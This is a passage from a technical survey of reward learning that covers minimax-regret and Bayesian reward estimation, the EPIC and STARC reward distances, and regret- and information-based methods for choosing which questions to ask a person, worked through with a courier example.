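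For example, suppose the courier's planner always picks a single best option, and a new service sends half the parcels by each route. At p = 0.5, this service is worth the average of the two routes. No value of x makes it the only best option, but its regret never exceeds 1. If the planner receives an x above 8, it takes the risky route, which has a worst-case regret of 1.5. If it receives an x below 8, it takes the sure route, which has a worst-case regret of 2. At exactly 8, all three options tie, and the planner might pick any of them. The learner can make it choose the split service only by giving it a reward with a bonus for splitting, and no reward in the feasible set has one. Such a reward is useful for steering the planner, but it is not an estimate of what anyone wants.

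When the aim is to estimate the reward itself, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error can also lie outside the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli take a feasible set whose corners are (1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1), and measure error by the largest mistake in any component. The smallest possible worst-case error is 1, and only (0, 0, 0) achieves it, because each component can be 1 or −1. But the components of every reward in the set sum to at least 1, so (0, 0, 0) is not in it.

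The benefit of choosing a reward robustly, rather than taking an arbitrary one from the feasible set, depends on the loss. If the loss is an ordinary distance, the robust choice can at best halve the worst-case error. With regret, which is not an ordinary distance, the improvement can be much larger. For example, the set of all rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal includes the reward that is zero everywhere. A planner given the zero reward may follow any policy, however bad. Giving it a reward under which only the expert's policy is optimal guarantees zero regret.

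### Computing the worst case with Rob-ReL

Lazzati and Metelli wrote an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for a narrower problem because no single simple algorithm finds the robust choice for every use. Rob-ReL estimates how much better one policy is than another from three kinds of feedback: demonstrations by an expert who may fall short by a stated amount, error-free comparisons of trajectories, and error-free comparisons of policies. To compare policies, a person might watch recordings of two drivers and say which drives better.

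Rob-ReL first uses recorded trajectories to estimate how often each policy visits each state and takes each action. For the demonstrations, it also explores the environment to estimate the transition dynamics, which are needed to calculate how well the best policy could have done. It then searches the feasible set for m and M, the smallest and largest possible differences in return between the two policies. The search is tractable because expected return is linear in the reward, which makes the feasible set convex. The algorithm outputs the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and the worst-case error, (M − m)/2. In the courier example with p = 0.5, the risky route's return minus the sure route's is between −1.5 and 2, so the algorithm would output 0.25 with a worst-case error of 1.75.

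Lazzati and Metelli proved that, with high probability, the error of Rob-ReL's answer exceeds the uninformativeness by at most a chosen ε, and that its estimate of the uninformativeness is also within ε. The number of trajectories that suffices grows, apart from logarithmic factors, at most in proportion to

S² · A · H⁵ / (ε²ξ²)

for S states, A actions and H steps. Doubling the length of the task therefore multiplies this bound by 32. The quantity ξ is a margin: some reward must satisfy every constraint with at least ξ to spare. This condition excludes an expert whom the learner assumes to be perfectly optimal, since nobody's regret can be below zero by a margin. The expert must have some allowance for error.

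The experiment uses a three-lane road with balls, squares and triangles on it, which a simulated person, Alice, values at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Rob-ReL has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left over five steps. The true answer is 0.39. From one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three trajectory comparisons, Rob-ReL found that the difference lay between −0.62 and 1.02, and returned 0.20 with a worst-case error of 0.82. An arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have been wrong by 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the six pieces of feedback did not settle which policy Alice preferred. The experiment is more an illustration than a test, because the algorithm was given the exact policies and transition probabilities instead of estimating them.

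The method extends to comparisons of two trajectories, demonstrations of nearly the worst possible behaviour, and statements such as "this policy is at least 80% as good as that one". It can also measure the worst-case error of another algorithm's answer. It does not find a minimax-regret policy, which is harder because finding the worst case then requires searching over competing policies as well as rewards.

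### Worst-case or average loss

A learner with a probability distribution over rewards can instead maximise its expected return. In the Bayesian approach, this distribution is a posterior, which the learner gets by updating a prior on the feedback. Lazzati and Metelli describe Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method as minimising the average loss, and their own as minimising the worst-case loss.

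Suppose the courier considers every x between 5 and 12 equally likely. The mean is 8.5, so the risky route has an expected return of 4.25 and the courier should always take it. The three strategies then compare as follows:

| Strategy at p = 0.5 | Worst-case regret | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always sure | 2 | 0.57 |
| Always risky | 1.5 | 0.32 |
| Risky with probability 4/7 | 0.86 | 0.43 |

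Avoiding the worst case costs the courier about 0.11 per trip on average.

The Bayesian choice is usually easier to compute. Because expected return is linear in the reward, averaging a policy's return over the posterior gives the same result as evaluating it once under the posterior's mean reward. The courier therefore needs only the mean of x and an ordinary planner. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) develops a similar idea for carrying an expert's behaviour over to new settings, using the centroid, or average, of the rewards that fit that behaviour. It derives explicit formulas for the centroid under three models of the expert, and the formulas depend only on the expert's policy and the states it visits.

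The main objection to averaging is that the choice may depend on the prior. If the courier instead starts with a 70% chance that x is below 8, spread evenly on each side of 8, the mean is 7.55 and the sure route becomes the better choice. Enough data normally corrects a bad prior, but it may not under partial identifiability, because rewards that predict the same data keep their relative prior probabilities however much data arrives. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume only that the true reward lies in the feasible set and don't assume a distribution over rewards.

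But the worst case depends on assumptions too, because they set the limits of the feasible set. If the courier can't rule out an x of 40, the sure route risks a regret of 16, and the minimax strategy is to take the risky route 91% of the time. The choice then depends largely on an extreme value that nobody considers likely. The result also depends on the scale of each candidate reward, since multiplying one candidate by 100 multiplies its regrets by 100. The courier example avoids this by fixing the values of the sure and bad outcomes at 4 and 0, and Lazzati and Metelli limit regrets by keeping every reward between 0 and 1.

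Averaging makes more sense when there is real evidence for the prior and losses even out over many trips. The worst case is a better guide when the prior is mostly a guess or a single large loss would be hard to recover from. Lazzati and Metelli also cite an intermediate approach by Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), which replaces the plain average with risk measures that can give bad outcomes more weight.

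### EPIC, a distance that ignores potential shaping

Researchers also want to compare two particular rewards, such as a learned reward and the known true one in a benchmark. Subtracting one reward from the other can mislead, because it makes a doubled reward look very different from the original, though both rank all policies identically, and makes a tiny reward look almost the same as its negative. High average accuracy on a test set can also mislead, because optimising the reward takes the agent into situations the test set may not cover.

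A common alternative is to train a policy on the learned reward and measure its performance. This takes a lot of computation, and a poor result may come from the training rather than the reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a good result can also mislead. If a user prefers A to B to C and the agent learns the ranking A, C, B, it behaves perfectly until A becomes unavailable, and then chooses C over B.

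Their own measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), works in two steps. The canonicalising step turns all rewards that differ only by potential shaping into one standard version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently from fixed distributions. A potential Φ(s) lowers both the reward for leaving s and the average reward for leaving s by Φ(s), so it cancels when the formula subtracts that average. The other terms remove the potential of the next state and any constant shift in the same way.

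The normalising step removes differences of scale by computing the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

Gleave and colleagues proved that EPIC limits the regret from following a policy that is optimal under the learned reward. If R is the true reward and D is the distance, the regret is at most

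16K · ‖R‖₂ · D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward and K measures how well the coverage distribution covers the transitions that the optimal policies make. The bound holds for any transition dynamics, including those of an environment the learner has never seen, as long as the coverage is adequate. It can be very loose, though. With 100 states, 4 actions, uniform coverage and γ = 0.99, the general limit on K is 40,000, and the factor multiplying ‖R‖₂ · D is then 64 million.

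In practice the distance predicted performance fairly well. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards for a maze in several ways, trained new policies on them, and scored the policies by the true reward. They repeated this in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

| Reward used for training | EPIC distance from the true reward | Return in the original maze | Return in the altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|
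| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, state only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, state and action | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The method that learned from demonstrations trains a policy alongside the reward. Those policies did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained from scratch on the same rewards failed. Judging the rewards only by the first policies would have hidden this problem.

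The last row shows why coverage matters. Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage to match the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it gives more reward than the real goal. The table's coverage distribution came from random movement, which rarely reaches that spot. When they mixed random movement with an expert's behaviour, the distance rose from 0.02 to 0.40. A low EPIC distance is therefore reassuring only if the coverage includes the places an agent would go to exploit an error.

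Wulfe and colleagues, in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), object that broad coverage leads EPIC to evaluate a learned reward on transitions unlike any in its training data, where the reward's values may be inaccurate. Their alternative, DARD, uses the transition dynamics to remove potential shaping, but they give no regret bound for it.

### STARC, a distance for a particular environment

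EPIC ignores potential shaping but not successor redistribution. With x = 10, swapping the values of the courier's good and bad outcomes makes no difference at p = 0.5, yet the EPIC distance between the original and swapped rewards is positive. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proposed a family of distances, Standardised Reward Comparison, that remove both kinds of difference. One way to do so is to replace R by

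c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where the average runs over the next states that the action can lead to, and V is the expected return of some fixed policy, such as choosing at random. Averaging over next states removes successor redistribution, and the V terms remove potential shaping. The next step divides the result by a measure of its size, such as the difference in return between the best and worst policies. An ordinary distance between the two standardised rewards then gives the answer.

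At p = 0.5 with x = 10, the risky route is worth 5, the sure route 4, and a random choice 4.5. The standardised values are 0.5 and −0.5, and dividing by the range of 1 leaves them unchanged. The swapped reward gives the same values, so the distance is zero. At p = 0.9 the swap changes which route is better, and the two standardised rewards are exact opposites. STARC therefore has to be recomputed for each environment. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues do not consider this a serious limitation, because a learner can estimate the distance from sampled transitions without knowing the probabilities.

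In return, STARC gives a stronger guarantee. Let J₁ be the expected return under the true reward and J₂ the expected return under the learned one. If switching from policy π₁ to policy π₂ does not lower J₂, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d,

where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant for the environment and the chosen version of STARC. This covers any change that looks like an improvement under the learned reward, including the partial improvements that real training produces. EPIC's original bound covers only optimal policies. For the learner that overvalues the ferry, the STARC distance is positive even though its best route is correct, because a half-trained policy might switch from the sure route to the ferry.

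Skalse, Motwani and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, which says that some switch of this kind always lowers J₁ by at least a fixed fraction of (max J₁ − min J₁) · d. A large STARC distance therefore always means a loss is possible. EPIC has no such lower bound. Gleave and colleagues explain that no distance can have one that holds in arbitrary environments, because if actions don't affect what happens next, even very different rewards may produce no regret.

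The two bounds also measure regret relative to different quantities, EPIC's to the size of the reward and STARC's to the range of returns available in the environment. Suppose x is 7.9 and the learner believes it is 8.1. The rewards are almost identical, so the EPIC distance is close to zero. But at p = 0.5 the learner takes the wrong route and loses 0.05, the most it could lose in that choice, so the STARC distance is as large as it can be. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prefer to measure regret relative to the range of returns because the absolute size of a loss depends on the arbitrary scale of the reward. That makes sense when the scale is arbitrary. But if the same units apply to many decisions, a loss of 2 in one is more serious than a loss of 0.05 in another, and minimax regret in fixed units is more informative than STARC.

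Skalse, Motwani and colleagues tested 223 measures of the difference between two rewards on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with the regret of optimal policies was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the corresponding version of STARC. Another version of STARC reached 0.873, but they leave open which version is best in general.

Estimates in larger environments are less reliable. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a version with potential shaping was 0.90, although the correct distance is zero. The estimated distance between opposite rewards was 1.71. The estimates ranked the rewards as expected, but they are too inaccurate to use in the regret bound.

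A distance between rewards can also measure how much ambiguity a kind of data leaves. Skalse and Abate group rewards that would produce the same data and define a group's diameter as the greatest distance between any two of its members. The largest and smallest diameters over all groups give the worst and best cases, but unlike the refinement order, they do not show which rewards remain indistinguishable. For a learner that watches an expert courier at p = 0.4 and plans for p = 0.5, the diameter is zero if the expert takes the risky route, so the learner already knows enough. If the expert takes the sure route, the diameter is as large as possible, so another question may be worth asking.

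## Choosing questions by the loss they prevent

In active reward learning, the learner chooses which questions to ask. Because each answer takes someone's time, it needs a score for ranking possible questions, called an acquisition function. One natural score is how much an answer would reveal about the reward. Another is how much the answer would improve the learner's decision. The two scores can rank different questions highest.

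### The value of an answer

Decision theorists call the expected improvement in the decision the value of information. If a is the answer to a question q, and G(π) is the return of policy π, then

VoI(q) = E[ max over π of E(G(π) | a) ] − max over π of E(G(π)).

To compute a question's value, the learner works out which policy it would choose after each possible answer and what return it would expect, then averages those returns. It then subtracts the expected return of the policy it would choose now. The value is zero if the learner would choose the same policy whatever the answer.

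Suppose p is 0.4 and the courier considers every x between 5 and 12 equally likely. The mean of x is 8.5, which makes the risky route worth 3.4, so without further information the courier takes the sure route. Here are three questions it could ask:

| Question | Information in the answer | Expected improvement in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Is x above 7? | 0.86 bits | 0 |
| Is x above 8.5? | 1 bit | 0.05 |
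| Is x above 10? | 0.86 bits | 0.11 |

A yes-or-no answer carries the most information, one bit, when yes and no are equally likely, as they are for "Is x above 8.5?" A yes to that question raises the mean of x to 10.25 and makes the risky route worth 4.1, so the courier gains 0.1 half the time. "Is x above 10?" carries less information but is worth more, because a yes, which has probability 2/7, raises the mean to 11 and the gain to 0.4. "Is x above 7?" carries as much information as the question about 10 but is worthless, because even after a yes the risky route is worth only 3.8. Learning x exactly would be worth no more than the question about 10, since the best route depends only on whether x is above or below 10.

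*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) also gives each question a penalty for the person's time and mental effort. A question is worth asking if its value exceeds this penalty. An improvement of 0.11 may not justify a question before a single delivery, but over a hundred deliveries at the same p it adds up to about 11.

The best question is about 10 because the two routes tie at that value. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) considered questions about whether an outcome's value exceeds some split point. They proved that, if the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, the best split point is always one where two strategies tie. The learner therefore has to score only a short list of split points.

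Chajewska and colleagues applied the method to prenatal testing. The two available tests differ in accuracy, timing and risk of miscarriage, so the best choice depends on how a woman values the possible outcomes. The model had 108 of these. Clinics often used one set of values for everyone. Chajewska and colleagues instead started from a probability distribution over values, fitted to the answers of other women, and then asked each new patient a few questions. Each question was a standard gamble, in which she said whether she would prefer a particular outcome for sure or a gamble between the best and worst outcomes with stated odds.

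They had answers from 51 women and tested the method on women left out of the fitting. With a loose threshold for stopping, the method asked 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age, and its recommendations lost 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A stricter threshold took 5.9 to 9.0 questions and cut the loss to between 0.001 and 0.015. The questions were also fairly easy, because people make most of their mistakes near the odds at which they are indifferent, and the odds in the first question were on average 0.41 away from that point.

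Some losses are well above the averages, including one of 0.28 under the loose threshold. The method also relies on its prior. A courier who wrongly rules out any x above 10 would see no value in asking about 10, and so would never discover the mistake.

### Bound queries and minimax regret

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the prior with upper and lower bounds on each entry of the reward (the reward for one action in one state). Their learner asks bound queries of the form "Is this entry at least b?" A yes raises the lower bound to b, and a no lowers the upper bound to b. The person never has to state a number, and the learner can pose the same question as a standard gamble, which is a choice between two options.

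Between questions, the learner computes the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, as in the previous section. Regan and Boutilier describe a policy by its visitation frequencies f(s, a), the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. Multiplying each frequency by the matching reward and adding up gives the expected return, written r·f. The minimax regret is then

min over f of [ max over g and r of (r·g − r·f) ],

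where g is a rival policy and r is any reward within the bounds. There are infinitely many pairs of g and r, so the algorithm builds up a short list of the ones that matter:

1. A linear program finds the policy f whose worst regret against the pairs on the list is smallest.
2. A second program searches all rewards within the bounds for the pair that gives f the most regret.
3. If that regret is no larger than the first program's figure, f is the answer. Otherwise the algorithm adds the new pair to the list and repeats.

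For the courier at p = 0.4, suppose the algorithm starts with the sure route. The worst pair is x = 12 with the risky route, for a regret of 0.8. Against that pair alone, the best policy is always to take the risky route, but that policy's worst pair is x = 5 with the sure route, for a regret of 2. Once both pairs are on the list, the first program takes the risky route with probability 2/7. Its expected regret is 0.57 against either pair, and the second program finds no pair with a higher regret.

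The second program is the slow part because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every state and action, so exact computation was feasible only for small environments. Regan and Boutilier also tried a faster version that lets these variables take fractional values. Its estimates of minimax regret were off by well under 10% on average.

They tested two heuristics for choosing the entry to ask about. "Halve largest gap" picks the entry with the widest bounds. "Current solution" weights the width Δ(s, a) by how often the minimax-regret policy f or its worst rival g visits the entry, and picks the entry with the highest value of

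max{ f(s, a)·Δ(s, a), g(s, a)·Δ(s, a) }.

Suppose the courier were also unsure about the reward for deliveries to an island that no van can reach. Choosing questions to halve the largest gap might lead to a question about the island, even though the island's current-solution score would be zero.

The main experiment used 20 random environments, each with 10 states, 5 actions and 50 reward entries. Simulated users answered according to a known true reward. With the current-solution heuristic, minimax regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per entry. The policy was already close to optimal after fewer than 50, and the learner needed the rest to prove it. The total width of the bounds was then still 67.8% of its original value, so the learner had proved its policy optimal while leaving most of the reward unspecified. It asked no questions about most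 entries and up to eight about a few. The heuristic of halving the largest gap cut the total width to 15.6%, but reduced regret more slowly.

Regan and Boutilier also simulated a controller that divides three units of computing resources between two servers as demand changes. The problem had 900 reward entries, and in practice a server would need heavy computation to answer a question about any of them. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the entries. When the learner instead planned for the highest worst-case return, its questions covered 68% of them.

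These results are strong evidence that an agent can act well while knowing far less than the full reward. But the simulated users never made mistakes, and the learner knew the transition dynamics. Real people may also call a state good because it leads to other good states, confusing its immediate reward with its long-term value. Both heuristics choose b crudely, by taking the midpoint of the bounds. If p = 0.4 and x is 9, the learner would ask about 8.5, 10.25 and 9.375 before it could be sure of the best route, although one question about 10 would have been enough.

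### Comparing plans that would regret each other

Bound queries ask about one reward entry at a time. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, instead show a person two complete paths for a robot and ask which is better. The robot's cost function is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. Let path A be optimal under weights u, and path B under weights v. The score for comparing them is

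P(u)·P(v)·[ r(A, v) + r(B, u) ],

where P(u) and P(v) are the probabilities of the weights given the answers so far, and r(A, v) is the cost of A under v divided by the lowest possible cost under v. A pair therefore scores highly if both sets of weights are plausible and each path would be a bad choice under the other's weights. For the courier, a ferry worth 3 for certain would never appear in such a comparison, because no x makes it the best route. The person would also have to compare the routes themselves, since a comparison of finished trips leaves out the odds.

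Wilde and colleagues compared this rule with one that asks the question expected to reveal the most about the weights. In simulations of a simple driving task with four features, the two rules found equally good paths, although the information rule estimated the weights more accurately. With more features, the maximum-regret rule did better. Three quarters of its trials had nearly converged after eight questions, while the information rule made little progress after the sixth. In the third task, a robot crossed a space with 18 areas that a user had marked as desirable or undesirable. The maximum-regret rule found the best path in nearly every trial within five questions.

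The comparisons were also easier, because paths with very different costs are easier to tell apart. In the simple driving task, the simulated user gave the correct answer 94% of the time, compared with 84% under the information rule. Wilde and colleagues did not test the rule on real people.

They also checked whether a good result in one scenario predicts a good result in another. In the simple driving task, the correlation between the loss from errors in the training scenario and in new ones was 0.92. For errors in the weights, it was only 0.28. In the task with marked areas, neither measure predicted results in new scenarios. Each weight concerned a single area, so a robot that had learned enough to cross one part of the space still knew little about the rest.

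To score a pair, the learner needs the optimal path for each set of weights. For the driving tasks, Wilde and colleagues computed these paths in advance for 200 sets of weights, which gave 40,000 possible pairs. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) see the need for optimal paths as the rule's main practical problem, since many robots have no efficient way to find the best trajectory for an arbitrary reward.

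### Asking where the current policy could lose most

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea to demonstrations. Their learner asks an expert what to do in the state where its current policy has the highest value-at-risk. To find that state, it draws many rewards from its posterior and computes the policy's regret from each state under each reward. The 95% value-at-risk of a state is the regret that the policy exceeds under only 5% of the sampled rewards.

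Suppose the courier works from three depots, where p is 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and acts as if x were 8.5. It takes the sure route at the first depot and the risky route at the other two. If every x from 5 to 12 is equally likely, the 95% value-at-risk at the three depots is about 0.7, 1.3 and 0, so the courier would ask the expert about the depot where p is 0.5.

In small gridworlds, the value-at-risk rule reduced the loss faster than a rule that selects states where the learner is most uncertain about the expert's action. In one example, the learner was uncertain what the expert would do in several states next to blue cells, but every path from those states had to cross blue, so the answers could not improve the policy. The learner asked about such a state twice under the uncertainty rule but only once under the value-at-risk rule. In an environment with sparse rewards, random questions took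 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst-case loss close to zero.

Brown and colleagues also let the learner show its own behaviour and ask the person to mark the good and bad parts. Here an information-based method learned more from each question, but it took 866 seconds to choose one, compared with 0.01 seconds for value-at-risk. The value-at-risk rule is fast partly because Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning already computes optimal values for each reward it samples. The rule would lose this advantage in an environment where those values are hard to compute.

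A high value-at-risk shows where the policy may do badly, but asking there may not help. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) points out that a loss measured from a starting state may come from a decision much later on the path. The paper compares value-at-risk with a new method that chooses questions by the information they should give about the policy's regret. In a 10×10 gridworld with two possible starting states, the new method reached zero regret within 50 questions and value-at-risk did worse. The two did about equally well in an 8×8 gridworld where the agent could start anywhere.

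### Asking only about relevant side effects

Sometimes the learner knows its goal but not which side effects the person would mind. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, give the example of a robot that has to turn off a switch. The shortest path dirties a carpet. Other paths require opening a door, and some also require moving a box. The robot treats each of these changes as forbidden until the person permits it.

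Most possible side effects are irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues first find the best policy assuming that every uncertain change is allowed. In the example, that policy crosses the carpet. They then forbid the changes this policy makes, find the next best policy, and repeat this for other combinations of forbidden changes. A side effect matters only if one of these policies would cause it. The robot never needs to ask about a third box or another closed door, because none of these policies would change them.

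If the robot may ask about only k side effects at once, it scores each possible set Q by

max over Q′ and C of [ u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C) ].

C is the set of changes the person would permit, Q′ is any other set of k side effects, and u(Q, C) is the return of the best policy the robot could safely follow after asking about Q. The score of Q is its maximum regret, which is the most return the robot could lose by asking about Q instead of Q′. The robot asks about the set with the lowest score.

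Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 simulated trials in a 6×6 grid with ten carpets. Their algorithm always found the best set by this criterion, much faster than an exhaustive search. A greedy method that built the set step by step did well for small k but fell behind as k grew, with the largest gap when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. With k close to ten, every method did well because there was little left to choose.

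The robot needs a complete model of its environment and must be able to find the best policy under many different sets of restrictions. In the worst case, the number of sets doubles with each additional relevant side effect. An approximate search may choose a worse question, but it doesn't make the robot unsafe, because the robot still makes only changes it knows the person permits.

### Recent versions

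Language models have made it possible to estimate the value of information for questions in ordinary language. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. For each question it could ask, it simulates the user's answers, updates the weights, and estimates how well it could then carry out the request. It asks only if the expected improvement over acting at once is greater than a penalty for asking.

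On a benchmark of household tasks with simulated users, the assistant satisfied 56–59% of the users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Even an assistant that always asked did about 6 points worse. In a separate question-answering test, when users could easily correct a mistake, the assistant often estimated that it was better to answer first. Its estimates depend on how well a language model can simulate the user's intentions and answers, and the experiments did not involve real users.

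Learners can also choose the situation in which they ask. Asking an expert courier for the best route at p = 0.4 is the same as asking whether x is above 10, so the choice of p sets the split point. *CRED* (2026) designs environments along with the trajectories for people to compare, and in a user study its questions were easier to answer. This requires a search over trajectories within a search over environments.

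Other recent methods still aim to learn the reward itself. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) chooses the query that should reveal the most about the reward weights. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) measures success by how accurately the learner predicts simulated preferences. Its best rule for choosing questions needed 413 questions to reach 10% error, compared with 563 for an information-based rule and 958 for random questions. But this measure gives every wrong prediction the same weight, whether or not it would lead to a worse decision.

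### When no single question is worth asking

Value-of-information calculations usually assume that the learner will act as soon as it receives the answer. This keeps the calculation manageable, but it can make every question look worthless when only a combination of answers would change the decision.

For example, suppose the courier discovers a shortcut that is worth 7 if the customer accepts both a van on the lawn and a parcel left outside, and 0 otherwise. Each is acceptable with probability 0.5, independently of the other. The shortcut is worth 1.75 on average, so the courier prefers the sure route at 4. A yes to one question raises the shortcut's expected value to only 3.5, which is still less than 4. Each question is therefore worth zero on its own, and a courier who scores them one at a time asks neither. But there is a 1/4 chance that both answers are yes, in which case the courier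 gains 3 by switching to the shortcut, so being able to ask both questions is worth 0.75.

Boutilier constructed a larger example with seven decisions. One is safe and worth about 0.75. Each of the others is a gamble that leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. The user loves two neighbouring outcomes out of six and dislikes the rest, but the system doesn't know which two. If it learns that the user loves a particular outcome, two pairs remain possible, and the best gamble is worth about 0.725. The safe decision is still better, so a method that looks only one question ahead asks nothing. If the system identified the pair, it could choose a gamble worth about 0.95, a gain of about 0.2 over the safe decision. Boutilier assumed that each question reduces utility by 0.02, so the gain would far exceed the loss from asking a few questions.

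His solution was to plan the whole conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a sequential decision problem in which the agent cannot see the true state. Here the hidden state is what the user wants, and the system can either ask another question or make its final decision. A question can then have value because it makes later questions worthwhile. Planning this way takes so much computation that Boutilier had to approximate the solution, and most of the training for a problem with only four outcomes took about 3.3 hours on a computer of the time. The system generally asked few questions, but it frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical ones.

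Many later methods look only one step ahead, including Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant. The maximum-regret and value-at-risk rules are also greedy, but they are less likely to stop too early because they measure how much the learner could lose rather than how much one answer would help. In Boutilier's example, the user could lose about 0.2 from the safe decision, so either score would stay above zero. However, neither rule plans the most efficient sequence of questions for settling the decision.

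Asking about several things at once is a simpler remedy. In the robot example of Zhang and colleagues, permission to move a box is useless unless the robot may also open the door, so asking about the box alone has no value. Asking about both can reveal a better path. This works only if the question covers everything that has to change together, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with their size. In a 2020 follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang and colleagues studied a robot that starts without a plan it knows to be safe. The robot asks questions in sequence and tries to cover as few side effects as possible before it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

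## Choosing questions by what they reveal about the best policy

Computing the value of information takes a lot of work. Bajgar and colleagues considered choosing demonstrations directly by how much they would reduce regret, but rejected the idea because each candidate question would need a new round of inference and planning for every plausible reward and response. Information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about some quantity, usually takes less work to compute because the learner can score a question without finding a new policy for each answer. The designer still has to choose that quantity.

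### Information about the whole reward

The standard choice is the full set of reward parameters. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, studied a robot that shows a person several trajectories and asks which is best. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the robot has to learn the weights w. If q is the person's answer, the score of a question is

I(w; q) = H(q) − E[H(q | w)],

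where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. H(q) measures how uncertain the robot is about the answer. The other term measures how uncertain the answer would remain even if the robot knew the weights, which is high when the person finds the options hard to tell apart. A question therefore scores well if the robot can't predict the answer but the person can give it with confidence.

Suppose the courier's learner asks a judge to choose between two identical trips. The learner can't predict the answer, so H(q) is 1 bit. But the judge can only pick at random, so the second term is also 1 bit and the score is zero.

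An earlier method, volume removal, gets this case wrong. It picks the question that should eliminate the most candidate weights, and Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the same trajectory twice gets the highest possible score. The method worked in practice only because the search usually stopped at another question before finding this one. Even then, the options were often hard to distinguish. A robot learning how fast to move, for instance, might ask someone to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second.

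In four simulated tasks, the simulated users gave 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers on average when questions were chosen by information gain, and 5.1 to 6.0 when they were chosen by volume removal. Information gain also needed fewer questions to bring the estimated weights close to the true ones. In a user study, 15 people answered questions about two simulated tasks and 12 people answered questions about a real robot. They found the information-gain questions easier, and in the simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour that resulted.

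*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) still uses this score for neural network reward models, whose many parameters make the necessary sampling difficult. But the score counts information about every parameter, including those that don't affect what the robot should do.

### The robot that collects food

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the resulting waste with a robot that collects food in a small grid containing a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. The robot can take only four steps, walls block some of the paths, and more food is always better. The robot doesn't know how much its owner likes each food, but it can ask for ratings.

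Only two policies could be best. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, but one also collects the apple and the other the corn. A robot would need to ask about all four items to learn the whole reward, but only about the apple and the corn to choose a policy.

Suppose the robot's beliefs about the ratings are independent and Gaussian, with a variance of 9 for the cherry and 1 for each of the other items. If all ratings are equally noisy, the most informative question about the reward is the one whose answer has the highest variance, so the standard rule selects the cherry. But the difference in return between the two policies is

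(cherry + apple) − (cherry + corn) = apple − corn,

which has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. Even an exact rating of the cherry leaves this variance at 2. An exact rating of the apple halves it to 1, and a rating of the corn then brings it to zero.

Choosing the question that reveals the most about the two policies' returns, instead of the reward, would not solve the problem. Each return has a variance of 10, of which the cherry contributes 9. An exact rating of the cherry gives 2.1 bits of information about the pair of returns, while a rating of the apple gives 0.5 bits. The robot would ask about the cherry again, and would learn a lot about how good both policies are without learning which is better.

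### Information about the difference between policies

Lindner and colleagues therefore designed a method, Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), that scores questions by what they reveal about differences in return. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw several rewards from the posterior and find a good policy for each. These are the candidates, the policies that could plausibly be best.
2. Find the two candidates π₁ and π₂ whose difference in return, G(π₁) − G(π₂), is most uncertain.
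3. Ask the question that should give the most information about this difference.
4. Update the posterior with the answer.

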